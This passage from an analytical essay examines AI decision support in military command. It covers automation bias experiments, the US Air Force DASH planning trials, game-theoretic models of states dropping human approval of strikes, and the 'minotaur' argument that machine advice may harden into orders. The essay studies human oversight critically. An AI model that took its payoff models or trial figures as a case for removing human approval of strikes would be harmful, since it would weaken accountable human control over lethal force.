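The survey is limited evidence about command because it asked troops in the field. Senior officers rarely physically abuse prisoners themselves, but they do get tired and cling to failing plans. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a hypothetical AI adviser called "Niner+" that has trained beside a commander for years and warns when fatigue or excitement is affecting the commander's decisions. Such an adviser would address the weakness without taking over the decision. Software that can flag or block a strike but cannot order one would do the same, although a wrongly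 blocked strike could also get soldiers killed.

### Smaller headquarters and lost skill

According to The Cove, a battlegroup of 600 to 1,200 troops has a headquarters with ten to fifteen staff, armoured vehicles, antennas and generators that run constantly. All of that helps an enemy find it. If AI did some of the staff's work, the headquarters could shrink, move more often or split up.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the enemy has a 50 per cent chance of destroying one large headquarters. If an army replaces it with three small ones, each able to run the battle alone and each with an independent 30 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing all three is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. But if all three depend on one data centre, and the enemy has a 20 per cent chance of disabling it, the chance of losing command rises to about 22 per cent. According to Wang and colleagues, some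 PLA engineers worry about attacks on computing centres and power plants for similar reasons. Each headquarters could run its own software instead, but it would need more power and might have to use a weaker model. Even if all this works, it is an argument for fewer staff, and the commander could still make the decisions.

Having fewer staff creates another problem, because future commanders learn in staff jobs. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz thought that good commanders had *coup d'œil*, the ability to quickly recognise a truth that most people would miss or see only after long reflection. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that this intuition comes from education, experience and repeated practice, and that officers who rely on AI get less of that practice. They add that officers who use similar models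 may all miss the same surprise.

The Cove calls this loss of skill "cognitive debt" and compares it to the decline of the map and compass. The loss becomes a problem when the system fails. It may also become a problem when the commander is killed, because the successor may defer to an inherited AI adviser that has more information about the battlegroup.

An officer who is supposed to overrule bad plans needs to know what a good one looks like, and has probably learned that by making plans. Defenders of delegation can reply that losing a skill does little harm once people no longer need it, as with gunners who no longer work out trajectories by hand, but this applies only if nobody has to step in. The loss of skill is therefore most damaging under the compromise in which machines decide and people supervise. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat suggest that officers should have to explain their reasoning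 for the record, practise challenging the system and keep a way of working without it. AI could also provide more practice by letting a captain fight hundreds of simulated battles, though whether this would develop the right instincts depends on how closely the simulations resemble war.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

Paul Scharre, an American analyst of autonomous weapons, thinks teams of people and machines, which he calls centaurs, will usually beat either alone. People would lead, contributing judgement and flexibility, while machines would provide speed, sensors and precision.

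Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, predict the reverse, with the machine doing the thinking. They call these teams minotaurs, after the creature with a bull's head on a human body. They base their prediction on the observation that AI has improved at cognitive tasks faster than robots have improved at physical ones, such as climbing through rubble or loading a gun. In Amazon's warehouses, software already decides what to fetch and from where, and people fetch it. An artillery crew that hauls and loads a gun while software chooses the targets would work in much the same way.

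Sparrow and Henschke expect advice from AI to turn into orders gradually, without anyone having to decide to put the machine in charge. Suppose a soldier's headset marks someone as a threat. The software has usually been right, and it can draw on drones and sensors that the soldier can't see, so ignoring it puts the squad at risk. Ignoring it starts to look irresponsible, and eventually the army treats it as disobedience. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that some systems described as centaurs, including the counter-rocket gun, are already minotaurs, with the machine in charge, because the operator is unlikely to contradict them.

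The argument is weakest in its claim that the machine has a better view than the soldier. The machine may have more sensors and still mistake a broom for a rifle when the soldier can see the difference from the doorway. Sparrow and Henschke also concede that machines cannot yet direct real operations. AI does well at wargames because it can learn by playing them many times, but military simulations do not yet represent weapons, units and terrain accurately enough for that practice to carry over to war.

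They find the prospect both likely and troubling. Sending soldiers to die on a machine's orders seems to treat them as mere tools, though the paper notes that human generals also sacrifice lives for larger purposes. It also admits that the contrast between minotaurs and centaurs is overdrawn, because an AI squad leader might report to a human captain. The same force can then look like a minotaur from inside the squad and a centaur from headquarters. They expect competition to settle the matter, because armies of minotaurs would beat armies of centaurs.

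### If a rival drops human approval

Whether competition really forces states to delegate depends on what they stand to gain and lose. Suppose two states each choose to keep human approval of strikes or drop it. Score the outcome where both keep it as 0, and define four quantities:

- a is the gain from being faster than a rival that keeps approval
- b is the loss to the slower side
- c is the cost of delegating whatever the rival does, such as wrong targets and dead friendly troops
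- d is the extra cost to each side when both delegate, mainly the risk of flash war

If only one state drops approval, it gets a − c and its rival gets −b. If both drop it, their speed advantages cancel out and each gets −c − d. Setting a = 4, b = 8, c = 1 and d = 2 gives the following payoffs, with the state's own payoff first and its rival's second.

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
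|---|---|---|
| State keeps approval | 0, 0 | −8, 3 |
| State drops approval | 3, −8 | −3, −3 |

A state does better by dropping approval whether its rival keeps it (3 instead of 0) or drops it (−3 instead of −8). Both states therefore drop it and get −3, though each would get 0 if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it occurs whenever a > c and b > c + d.

Different costs produce different games.

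| Payoff to one state | c = 1, d = 2 | c = 5, d = 2 | c = 1, d = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep approval | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state drops it | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Only the rival drops it | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Both drop it | −3 | −7 | −9 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |

Mutual restraint is stable when c is greater than a, as in the middle column, because a state that expects its rival to keep approval then has no reason to drop its own. But with these numbers, keeping approval is the better choice only if the state thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

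Fear of flash war does not have the same effect, because it raises d, which matters only when both sides delegate. The result is a game of chicken in which each side wants to delegate while the other holds back. Restraint becomes stable when delegating alone hurts a state, for example because its software repeatedly bombs the wrong buildings, or when the speed advantage is small.

Restraint can also survive in a prisoner's dilemma if the states face each other repeatedly and each would respond to a violation by permanently dropping approval. With the payoffs in the first column, a state must value the next round at least half as much as the present one, or about 71 per cent as much if a violation goes unnoticed for two rounds. Violations would be hard to notice because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether an officer read anything before clicking "approve". A state could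 also change the setting on the first day of a war, and a decisive first attack might leave no later round in which to punish the violation.

States also have more than two choices. A state could match its rival by automating missile defence, where speed matters most, and keep human approval for attacks on cities. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* points out that the Geneva Conventions bind a state even if its opponent ignores them. A government that takes this seriously would count unlawful strikes as part of c.

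### Chinese doctrine and its doubts

American arguments about competition usually concern China. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) argues that a 2020 text from China's National Defense University made "intelligentized warfare", the PLA's term, the dominant model of future conflict. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found that Chinese writers expected "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become normal, with AI and officers each compensating for the other's weaknesses.

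Some writers expect AI eventually to do more than help commanders. Takagi surveyed roughly 370 articles on military theory from 2023, of which 132 mentioned military AI and 40 covered its use in decisions. Some described three phases. AI would first help commanders, for instance by answering questions about similar wars in the past. It would then draft whole operational plans from a commander's guidance, and finally it would dominate decisions from planning through to combat. The evidence offered for the last phase included AI outscoring 90 per cent of candidates in the US bar exam, but that exam is a poor test of military command. Other articles maintained that people would remain in charge of the battlefield for the foreseeable future.

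The PLA also has its own reason to want machine advice. It has long complained of "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 PLA procurement requests and concluded that the PLA sees decision support as a way to compensate for such weaknesses. One request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over more than 200 miles. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments more than a finished command system.

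Chinese experts have raised many doubts about military AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) analysed 59 papers published between 2020 and 2022. In these papers, experts feared that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate wars and kill civilians or friendly troops, and some argued that no test could cover every situation in a future war. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 and found worries about scarce data, enemy deception and AI hallucinations, but little about escalation. The two reviews drew on different publications, so this may not mean that the concern has faded. Wang and colleagues also found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up the decision loop, and no evidence of actual use.

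None of this shows that China has dropped human approval or is about to. But the Chinese experts in Bresnick's study thought the United States was ahead in military AI, while many Americans feared that China was. Two states with those beliefs could easily have less than the 50 per cent confidence that restraint requires in the example above, even if neither has delegated much.

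## Trials of AI planners against human staffs

Faster decisions help only if enough of them are right, so supporters of delegation need evidence about the quality of machine-made plans as well as their speed. The US Air Force has produced some in a series of trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Programmers in Las Vegas wrote software for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force then tested the software in simulated combat. Each of the three trials in 2025 covered a different part of the managers' work.

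| Trial | Task | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April | List possible actions | Baseline | Three times as many valid solutions, similar error rate |
| DASH-2, July | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, similar error rate |
| DASH-3, September | Write full courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% valid | Under a minute, 97% valid for the best tool |

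### Listing actions and choosing weapons

In DASH-1, American and Canadian battle managers had to work out which actions, from attack to rescue or resupply, were possible, permitted and desirable in each situation. They first fought a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with software that four companies and a military team had just written. In an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reported that crews with the software decided seven times faster on average. But every crew used the software second, so practice may explain part of the gain. The Air Force could have tested for this by having half the crews start with the software.

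In the DASH-2 trial, six companies and a military team were asked for software that picks the best available weapon for a target, with options including aircraft, army missile defence batteries, navy destroyers and satellites. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the programme, told reporters that people took 16 minutes and the software eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was 400 times faster per plan, taking 0.8 seconds for each of ten plans against 320 seconds for each of three. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the trial, said the software was only sixteen times faster in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. His figure may include the time people spent using the software, but neither officer explained the difference.

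They also seemed to disagree about quality. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, said the software was about as accurate as people, while Claude said that not all of its plans would work. Both can be true, because people make bad plans too. If people and software both get 70 per cent of their plans right, three human plans contain about one bad plan and ten machine plans contain about three, so someone has more bad plans to find even though the error rate is the same.

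The mistakes may also be hard to spot. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon for a cloudy day. The aircraft, weapon and target could all look sensible to an officer who did not check the weapon's sensor against the forecast.

One company's tool got about 70 per cent of its recommendations right. Ohlund said that a single fix would have raised this to more than 90 per cent, which implies that one flaw caused about two-thirds of the errors. Developers can correct such a flaw in every future plan at once, whereas an air force has to retrain its officers one by one.

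An officer who asks for ten plans in the hope that at least one will work is worse off if the plans share a flaw. If each plan had an independent 30 per cent chance of failing, all ten would fail only about six times in a million, but if they all shared the same flaw, all ten could fail up to 30 per cent of the time.

### 97 per cent against 48 per cent

DASH-3 required full courses of action, with routes, timing, fuel and supporting forces. British crews joined the Americans and Canadians. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled navy ship. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the human plans.

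Ohlund explained some of the gap in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Most of the participants had trained for air operations, and the trial deliberately gave them problems outside their field. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants worked on unclassified substitutes for their normal systems, under deliberate time pressure. They had first read about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data, which they often forgot or misremembered.

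War also brings stress, unfamiliar problems and forgotten details, so a tool that outperforms inexperienced officers in those conditions could be very useful. But the 48 per cent is weak evidence of how an experienced staff from several services would perform on its own equipment.

The winning tool's developers had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative guidance in a form the software could use. In a war, someone would have to keep doing this as new reports arrived, so the comparison should include the time it takes.

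Comparing the best tool with typical human performance widens the gap further. Suppose seven tools are equally good and 85 per cent of their plans are valid. If each tool writes 20 plans, the highest score will average about 95 per cent, because at least one tool will usually score above 85 per cent by chance. This effect could not explain a lead of 49 percentage points, but it could make a good tool look nearly perfect. The Air Force's account gives no score for the average tool or the best human crew.

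The Air Force also graded the results of its own trial. Its account leaves out how many plans were graded, what made a plan valid, and whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Independent judges who didn't know the source of each plan could have made the result much more convincing.

The simulation also could not fully include weather, so organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. Since Claude's example of a bad plan in DASH-2 involved cloud, a high score in DASH-3 does not show that the developers had solved that problem. The software also did not face a real enemy trying to deceive its sensors or learn its patterns of behaviour.

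The Air Force counts 13 steps between a problem and an executable plan, and even a tool that gets 97 per cent of its plans right would handle only one of them. If software did every step with the same accuracy, errors were independent and nobody caught any, the whole plan would be right about 67 per cent of the time (0.97¹³).

The most useful missing figure is the share of plans that were valid when people and the best tool worked together. It could be lower than the 97 per cent the tool achieved alone. Suppose officers review 100 of the tool's plans and correct all three bad ones, but also rewrite ten good ones. If half the rewritten plans fail, roughly the human rate in DASH-3, 95 valid plans remain. If only 70 of the tool's plans had been valid, the same officers would have raised the total to 95. The value of human review therefore depends on the quality of the tool and on whether officers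 leave good plans unchanged.

In May 2026 the Air Force ran MASH, a larger trial that linked several tools. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, one captain said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for each task, but with the software it could complete five or six in that time. This is closer to the comparison that matters, between the same team with and without the software, but a week of practice may explain some of the gain, and the account gives no error rate. A later DASH trial used ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no performance figures.

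### Checking 300 plans

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent a minute on each solution would need five hours to check those for one problem and 100 hours to check all 6,000.

She can carry out only one plan, though, so she could stop at the first valid one. If a fraction v of the plans are valid, the errors are independent, and each check takes t minutes and never goes wrong, the search takes an average of

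t / v

minutes. With v at 70 per cent and one-minute checks, this is less than a minute and a half. But if a proper check takes ten minutes, the search takes about 14, almost as long as the staff in DASH-2 took to write three plans themselves. How much time the software saves then depends mainly on how quickly people can check a plan, and hardly at all on whether it wrote the plan in eight seconds or eighty.

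This search finds a workable plan, which may be far from the best. To find the best of 300 plans, the officer would probably need software to rank them. The DASH-2 tools ranked plans, and Ohlund said they did so based on the commander's intent and the changing situation. Commanders usually express intent in words, so someone has to turn it into rules or numbers.

Suppose the software scores two plans for attacking the bridge out of 100. Plan A gets 90 for destroying the bridge and 40 for sparing people nearby, while Plan B gets 75 and 80. If destroying the bridge has weight w and sparing people has weight 1 − w, Plan A ranks higher when

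90w + 40(1 − w) > 75w + 80(1 − w)

which means when w is more than about 0.73. A developer who sets the weight at 0.75 puts Plan A first, and one who sets it at 0.70 puts Plan B first. The officer approves the strike either way, but the developer has decided how much the bridge matters compared with the people near it.

A commander could keep that decision by setting the weight herself and seeing how adjusting it changes the ranking. She gives up less control by letting software discard plans that exceed an aircraft's range or hit something on the no-strike list, because her staff can test those rules on cases with known answers.

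The staff can also check the ranking by sampling. If they examine 30 rejected plans at random and find none better than the top-ranked one, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than a tenth of the rejects are better. With 299 rejects, that could still leave almost 30 better plans. The check takes half an hour at a minute per plan, so it is more practical in exercises before a war than during a fight.

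Linking tools filters the options further. According to *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), one tool in MASH recommended actions, another ranked the weapons or other capabilities for each action, and a third added supporting forces to the ranked choices. If the first tool failed to suggest blocking the road, nothing would prompt the other two to plan for it.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

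*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported a claim from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. The corps helped develop Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

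This would be a hundredfold reduction, but the report doesn't define the performance that the corps matched. It could mean targets per hour, time per target or accuracy, and an army could improve one of these at the expense of another. Probasco used unattributed interviews, press reports and a visit to one exercise to explain how the Army built the system. The 2003 cell fought a real war, while the corps trained in simulations and fired at practice targets. Satellites, networks and computers also improved over the two decades between them, so AI doesn't account for the whole difference. The staff count also depends on who is included in the cell, since some of the work may have moved to analysts and contractors elsewhere.

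Some reduction in staff is still plausible. Maven gave army staffs easier access to satellite images, highlighted possible targets, and passed each request from the analyst to its approvers and then to a firing unit, much of which staffs had done by hand. A program that finds and forwards information can replace many people without making command decisions. In these exercises, people still chose and approved the targets.

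US forces have since used Maven in combat. CSIS reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before, but that figure does not measure how many of the targets were the right ones.

### Staffs working with language models

DASH problems took minutes, but Army staff colleges have tried language models on slower work, including mission analysis, in which a staff identifies its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a plan. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial in which 14 students took about five hours, or about 70 person-hours, while two students with AI agents took two hours, or four person-hours.

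The organisers rated the AI version 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the software could not draw. The AI version also lacked a risk assessment, which the organisers blamed on gaps in their own instructions. The scale treated the students' brief as the correct answer, so the AI version could lose marks where it differed, even if it was better.

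*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) used a better standard. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with a packet of documents, and 1,257 items for judging a mission analysis. The best of the 20 recent models tested got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, the pass rate was 58 per cent for facts stated in a single document and 33 per cent for judgements that a model had to infer. In one crisis, the United States is protecting Cuban civilians while preparing separate plans for regime change. A good brief would include the warning that the two must be kept apart, or the protection will look like an invasion.

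About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions, which are hard to catch because a reader can check that every sentence is correct and still not notice what is missing. The models did especially badly at identifying the information a commander would need before deciding, passing only 31 per cent of those items. One model's content filter cut off all of its briefs on one crisis and four out of five on another, which would be a serious fault in a headquarters that depended on that model.

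The study included no briefs written by humans, so these scores don't show that the models are worse than a human staff. Experts also often disagreed about whether a brief had met a requirement, with agreement of about 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Wargames test a later stage, when staff play out a plan against an imagined enemy. In November 2025, two groups of 16 students at the US Army Command and General Staff College used a language model to judge the results of each move. According to Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026), they completed nine turns between them in under three hours, while groups without AI managed one or two each. The model also identified a fuel shortage that the students responsible for supplies had missed.

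The students had to correct the AI repeatedly, for example when it underestimated how many missiles the enemy would fire at once. They spent 60 to 90 seconds checking each result, which was typically 800 to 1,200 words long. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, one person needs three to five minutes just to read that much. Sixteen people could split the text, but then nobody would check whether the parts fitted together.

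A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI throughout a field exercise in Louisiana. Three of its officers wrote an account for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Once, the lead planner talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes, and half an hour later software had turned the transcript into a draft order. The brigade produced three full orders in about 23 hours each, which the officers considered much faster than most brigades.

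The officers kept AI out of choosing the course of action. The planner, the commander and the operations officer worked that out at a map, and the software wrote down their decisions. It still got unit names wrong, invented control measures and miscalculated travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors by checking everything. The officers could report only the errors somebody noticed, so the true number may be higher.

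Planners may find AI most useful for work they are least able to check. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, studied exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College and found that students were keener to use a language model outside their own speciality. An artillery officer, for instance, used it more readily when he had to plan supplies. Specialists often found its answers redundant. The same pattern could explain part of the result of DASH-3, where software beat air specialists on problems that extended well beyond air operations.

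An officer who knows little about supplies gains a lot from the software's answer but may not notice when it is wrong. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe an Army War College wargame in July 2025 in which a team adopted an AI-generated plan that ignored limits on its resources. The players took 30 minutes to notice, and even then one of them defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and one team is too small a sample to establish how common such over-trust is.

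## Experiments on how people use machine advice

The War College player who defended an unworkable plan because a machine had approved it showed automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine. The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when psychologists such as Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people used automated cockpit aids. They warned that people could let such aids replace "vigilant information seeking and processing".

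*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms of automation bias. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as approving a strike on buses that software has labelled as armoured vehicles. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, such as missing armoured vehicles that the software did not label.

People can also trust machines too little, rejecting advice that is more reliable than their own judgement. The name for this, algorithm aversion, comes from later research on forecasting, which found that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Too much trust can be deadly, as with the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and so can too little, as with the crew of USS Vincennes, who rejected a correct computer identification in 1988 and shot down an airliner.

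The aim is calibration, which means trusting advice as much as its accuracy warrants. A calibrated officer still makes mistakes. If software is right 95 per cent of the time, and she is less accurate and can't tell which 5 per cent is wrong, she should follow all of its advice and will be wrong one time in twenty. One bad outcome therefore doesn't prove automation bias. To detect it, researchers need to know how accurate the advice was and what the person could have checked.

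### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit. In the ten rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and parts of the aircraft were hidden.

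After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They read that the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. In about one in nine rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

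Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The researchers estimated that people with the least background switched 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. They compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

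Changing an answer is often right, but the main analysis counted a switch the same way whether the advice was right or wrong. The curve therefore shows who followed the machine more, but not who followed it too much. An appendix comes closer to measuring calibration. Among people who had done badly during practice, those with little AI background improved their answers in only about half of the switches that affected accuracy, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most.

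### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey for a little extra credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

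The test for automation bias used only the five easier rounds, because in the harder ones a key feature could be completely hidden, making the advice impossible to check. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public.

The paper also gives adjusted rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, which are about twice as high because the denominator is different. The lower rates are errors as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. Cadets made 20 errors in 516 such rounds, and the public made 143 in 1,592. The higher rates are based on only the 870 rounds in the analysis where the advice was wrong, and are adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. On both measures, cadets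 made this error less than half as often as the public.

It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped, and the cadets did know more about AI. But once the analysis controlled for group, neither AI background nor practice scores predicted these errors. Something else about the cadets could explain the gap, such as how the academy selects them or how seriously they took the survey. During practice, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, which is about what guessing would achieve, so some of the public may not have been trying.

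Cadets also responded more than the public did to descriptions of the adviser's testing. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they read that it was well tested and 4.6 per cent when they read that it was still in testing, while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but in this experiment the advice was wrong equally often under both descriptions. The same habit could make officers vulnerable to a supplier that exaggerates its testing.

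### Recounting aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the public's. They conclude that whatever protected cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice. But the counts seem to include people who had nothing to reject.

The paper defines aversion as rejecting correct advice, but its totals appear to include rounds where the AI's advice matched the participant's first answer. A cadet who answered "enemy", saw the AI agree and kept her answer would then have counted as averse to its advice. Each participant played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, and 702 members of the public about 1,560. The paper's totals of 516 and 1,592 are close to these figures, which suggests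 that they cover all such rounds.

The size of the figures also suggests that, in most of the cases the paper counts as aversion, cadets had already chosen the right answer. If half of the advice was right, cadets received right advice in about 258 rounds. The 229 reported cases of aversion would then mean that they rejected right advice 89 per cent of the time, which is much less likely.

One can make a rough correction by assuming that half the advice was right and that people's first answers were as accurate as in practice.

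| Estimates for the easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right, advice wrong | 199 | 414 |
| Switched to the wrong answer | 20 (10%) | 143 (35%) |
| First answer wrong, advice right | 59 | 382 |
| Switched to the right answer | 29 (49%) | 78 (20%) |
| Rejected right advice | 30 (51%) | 304 (80%) |

On these estimates, real aversion occurred in about 6 per cent of all the cadets' rounds and 19 per cent of the public's, far below the published 44 and 45 per cent. The cadets may also have been much better at accepting right advice when they needed it, contrary to the paper's conclusion. But small changes in the inputs can alter the estimates substantially. If the cadets received right advice in 270 rounds rather than 258, the estimate of their useful switches rises from 29 to 41. Only the original data, sorted by whether the advice contradicted the first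 answer, could settle the question.

The experiment has other limits. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots spread widely in between. They argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, but attitudes to an AI adviser might depend on it. Participants were students who faced no danger, and their mistakes harmed no one. The design also could not detect errors of omission, because people could change an answer only after receiving advice. An analyst who relies on software to flag the one important minute in hours of video is exposed to that kind of error.

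### When review improves on the machine

Suppose a person and a machine each choose between two answers, such as friend and enemy, and their errors are independent. The person is right with probability h and the machine with probability a. When they disagree, the person defers to the machine in a fraction f of cases.

Both are right with probability ha. The person alone is right with probability h(1 − a), and she keeps her answer in a fraction 1 − f of those cases. The machine alone is right with probability a(1 − h), and she accepts its answer in a fraction f of those cases. Their joint accuracy is therefore

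ha + (1 − f)h(1 − a) + fa(1 − h) = h + f(a − h)

If a person is right 80 per cent of the time, the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, and the person defers to the machine in half of their disagreements, their joint accuracy is 85 per cent, which is lower than the machine's alone. However often the person defers, joint accuracy cannot exceed 90 per cent, because it always lies between the two separate accuracies.

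To do better than both, she has to defer more often when the machine is right than when it is wrong. Let r be the fraction of disagreements in which she defers when the machine is right, and w the fraction when it is wrong. Joint accuracy becomes

h + ra(1 − h) − wh(1 − a)

| Defers when the machine is right | Defers when it is wrong | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 85.0% |
| 70% | 40% | 89.4% |
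| 90% | 50% | 92.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 98.0% |

As the second row shows, some ability to tell good advice from bad may not be enough. To beat the machine, she must satisfy

(1 − w) / (1 − r) > [a / (1 − a)] / [h / (1 − h)]

The left side is how often she sticks to her own judgement when she is right, divided by how often she does so when she is wrong. The right side is the machine's odds of being right divided by hers. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, she must be 2.25 times as likely to stick to her judgement when she is right as when she is wrong. If it is right 97 per cent of the time, she must be about eight times as likely.

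People may also become less careful as machines improve. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Greater accuracy could therefore make human review less likely to help, because there are fewer errors to find and people look less carefully for them.

The aircraft experiments fit the formula. On the estimates above, the public switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, so the advice lowered their accuracy by about 4 percentage points. It raised the cadets' accuracy by about 2 points, but that gain could be chance. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, cites research from other fields in which teams of people and AI did worse than the better of the two working alone.

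Real decisions differ from the model in ways that can make human review either less or more useful. Errors are often not independent, since smoke over a road can mislead both an analyst and an image recognition system. If both mistake the buses for armour, no disagreement prompts a second look. But a reviewer can also choose which cases deserve more time, or ask for information the machine never had.

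The formula also counts all mistakes equally. For example, a machine might make 30 errors in 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them strikes on civilians and 20 missed targets. Suppose a cautious reviewer stops 8 of the strikes on civilians but also refuses 40 valid strikes. Total errors rise to 62 and accuracy falls from 97 to about 94 per cent, but wrongful strikes fall from 10 to 2. A commander could reasonably prefer that result. Whether human review is worth keeping therefore depends on which mistakes it prevents, as well as how many.

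### Israeli soldiers and strike recommendations

Caution about civilian deaths seems to affect how soldiers treat machine advice. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI system for recommending targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky describes the study in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians might die. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

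This differs from the West Point result, where cadets were about as likely to change their answers after advice from a human as after advice from an AI. The stakes may explain the difference, since the cadets were naming aircraft and the Israelis were deciding whether to approve strikes. Earlier research suggests people become more reluctant to rely on algorithms as the stakes rise.

The result is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends, but weaker evidence that they trust machines too little. If human intelligence officers are more accurate than the software, or better at noticing signs of civilians, soldiers are right to approve fewer of the software's strikes. An experiment also can't reproduce a long war in which the same officer sees hundreds of recommendations and her superiors want more strikes. Shereshevsky himself urges caution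 about a single study.

More detailed information about the recommendations closed the gap between human and machine sources. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), such explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations". Explanations help calibration if they raise approval of sound recommendations (r in the formula) more than approval of unsound ones (w). If they raise both equally, they are only persuasive.

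A third possibility is that people take little notice of the machine. The Australian Army Research Centre's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes simulated battles in 2024 in which participants had to decide whether to shoot, with or without AI that labelled items on the screen. It reports that the AI's inputs made no detectable difference to their choices. Participants may have ignored the aids, or some may have used them well and others badly, so that the effects cancelled out. In either case, an army that bought such a system to prevent wrongful shootings would have gained little.

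### What senior officers trust

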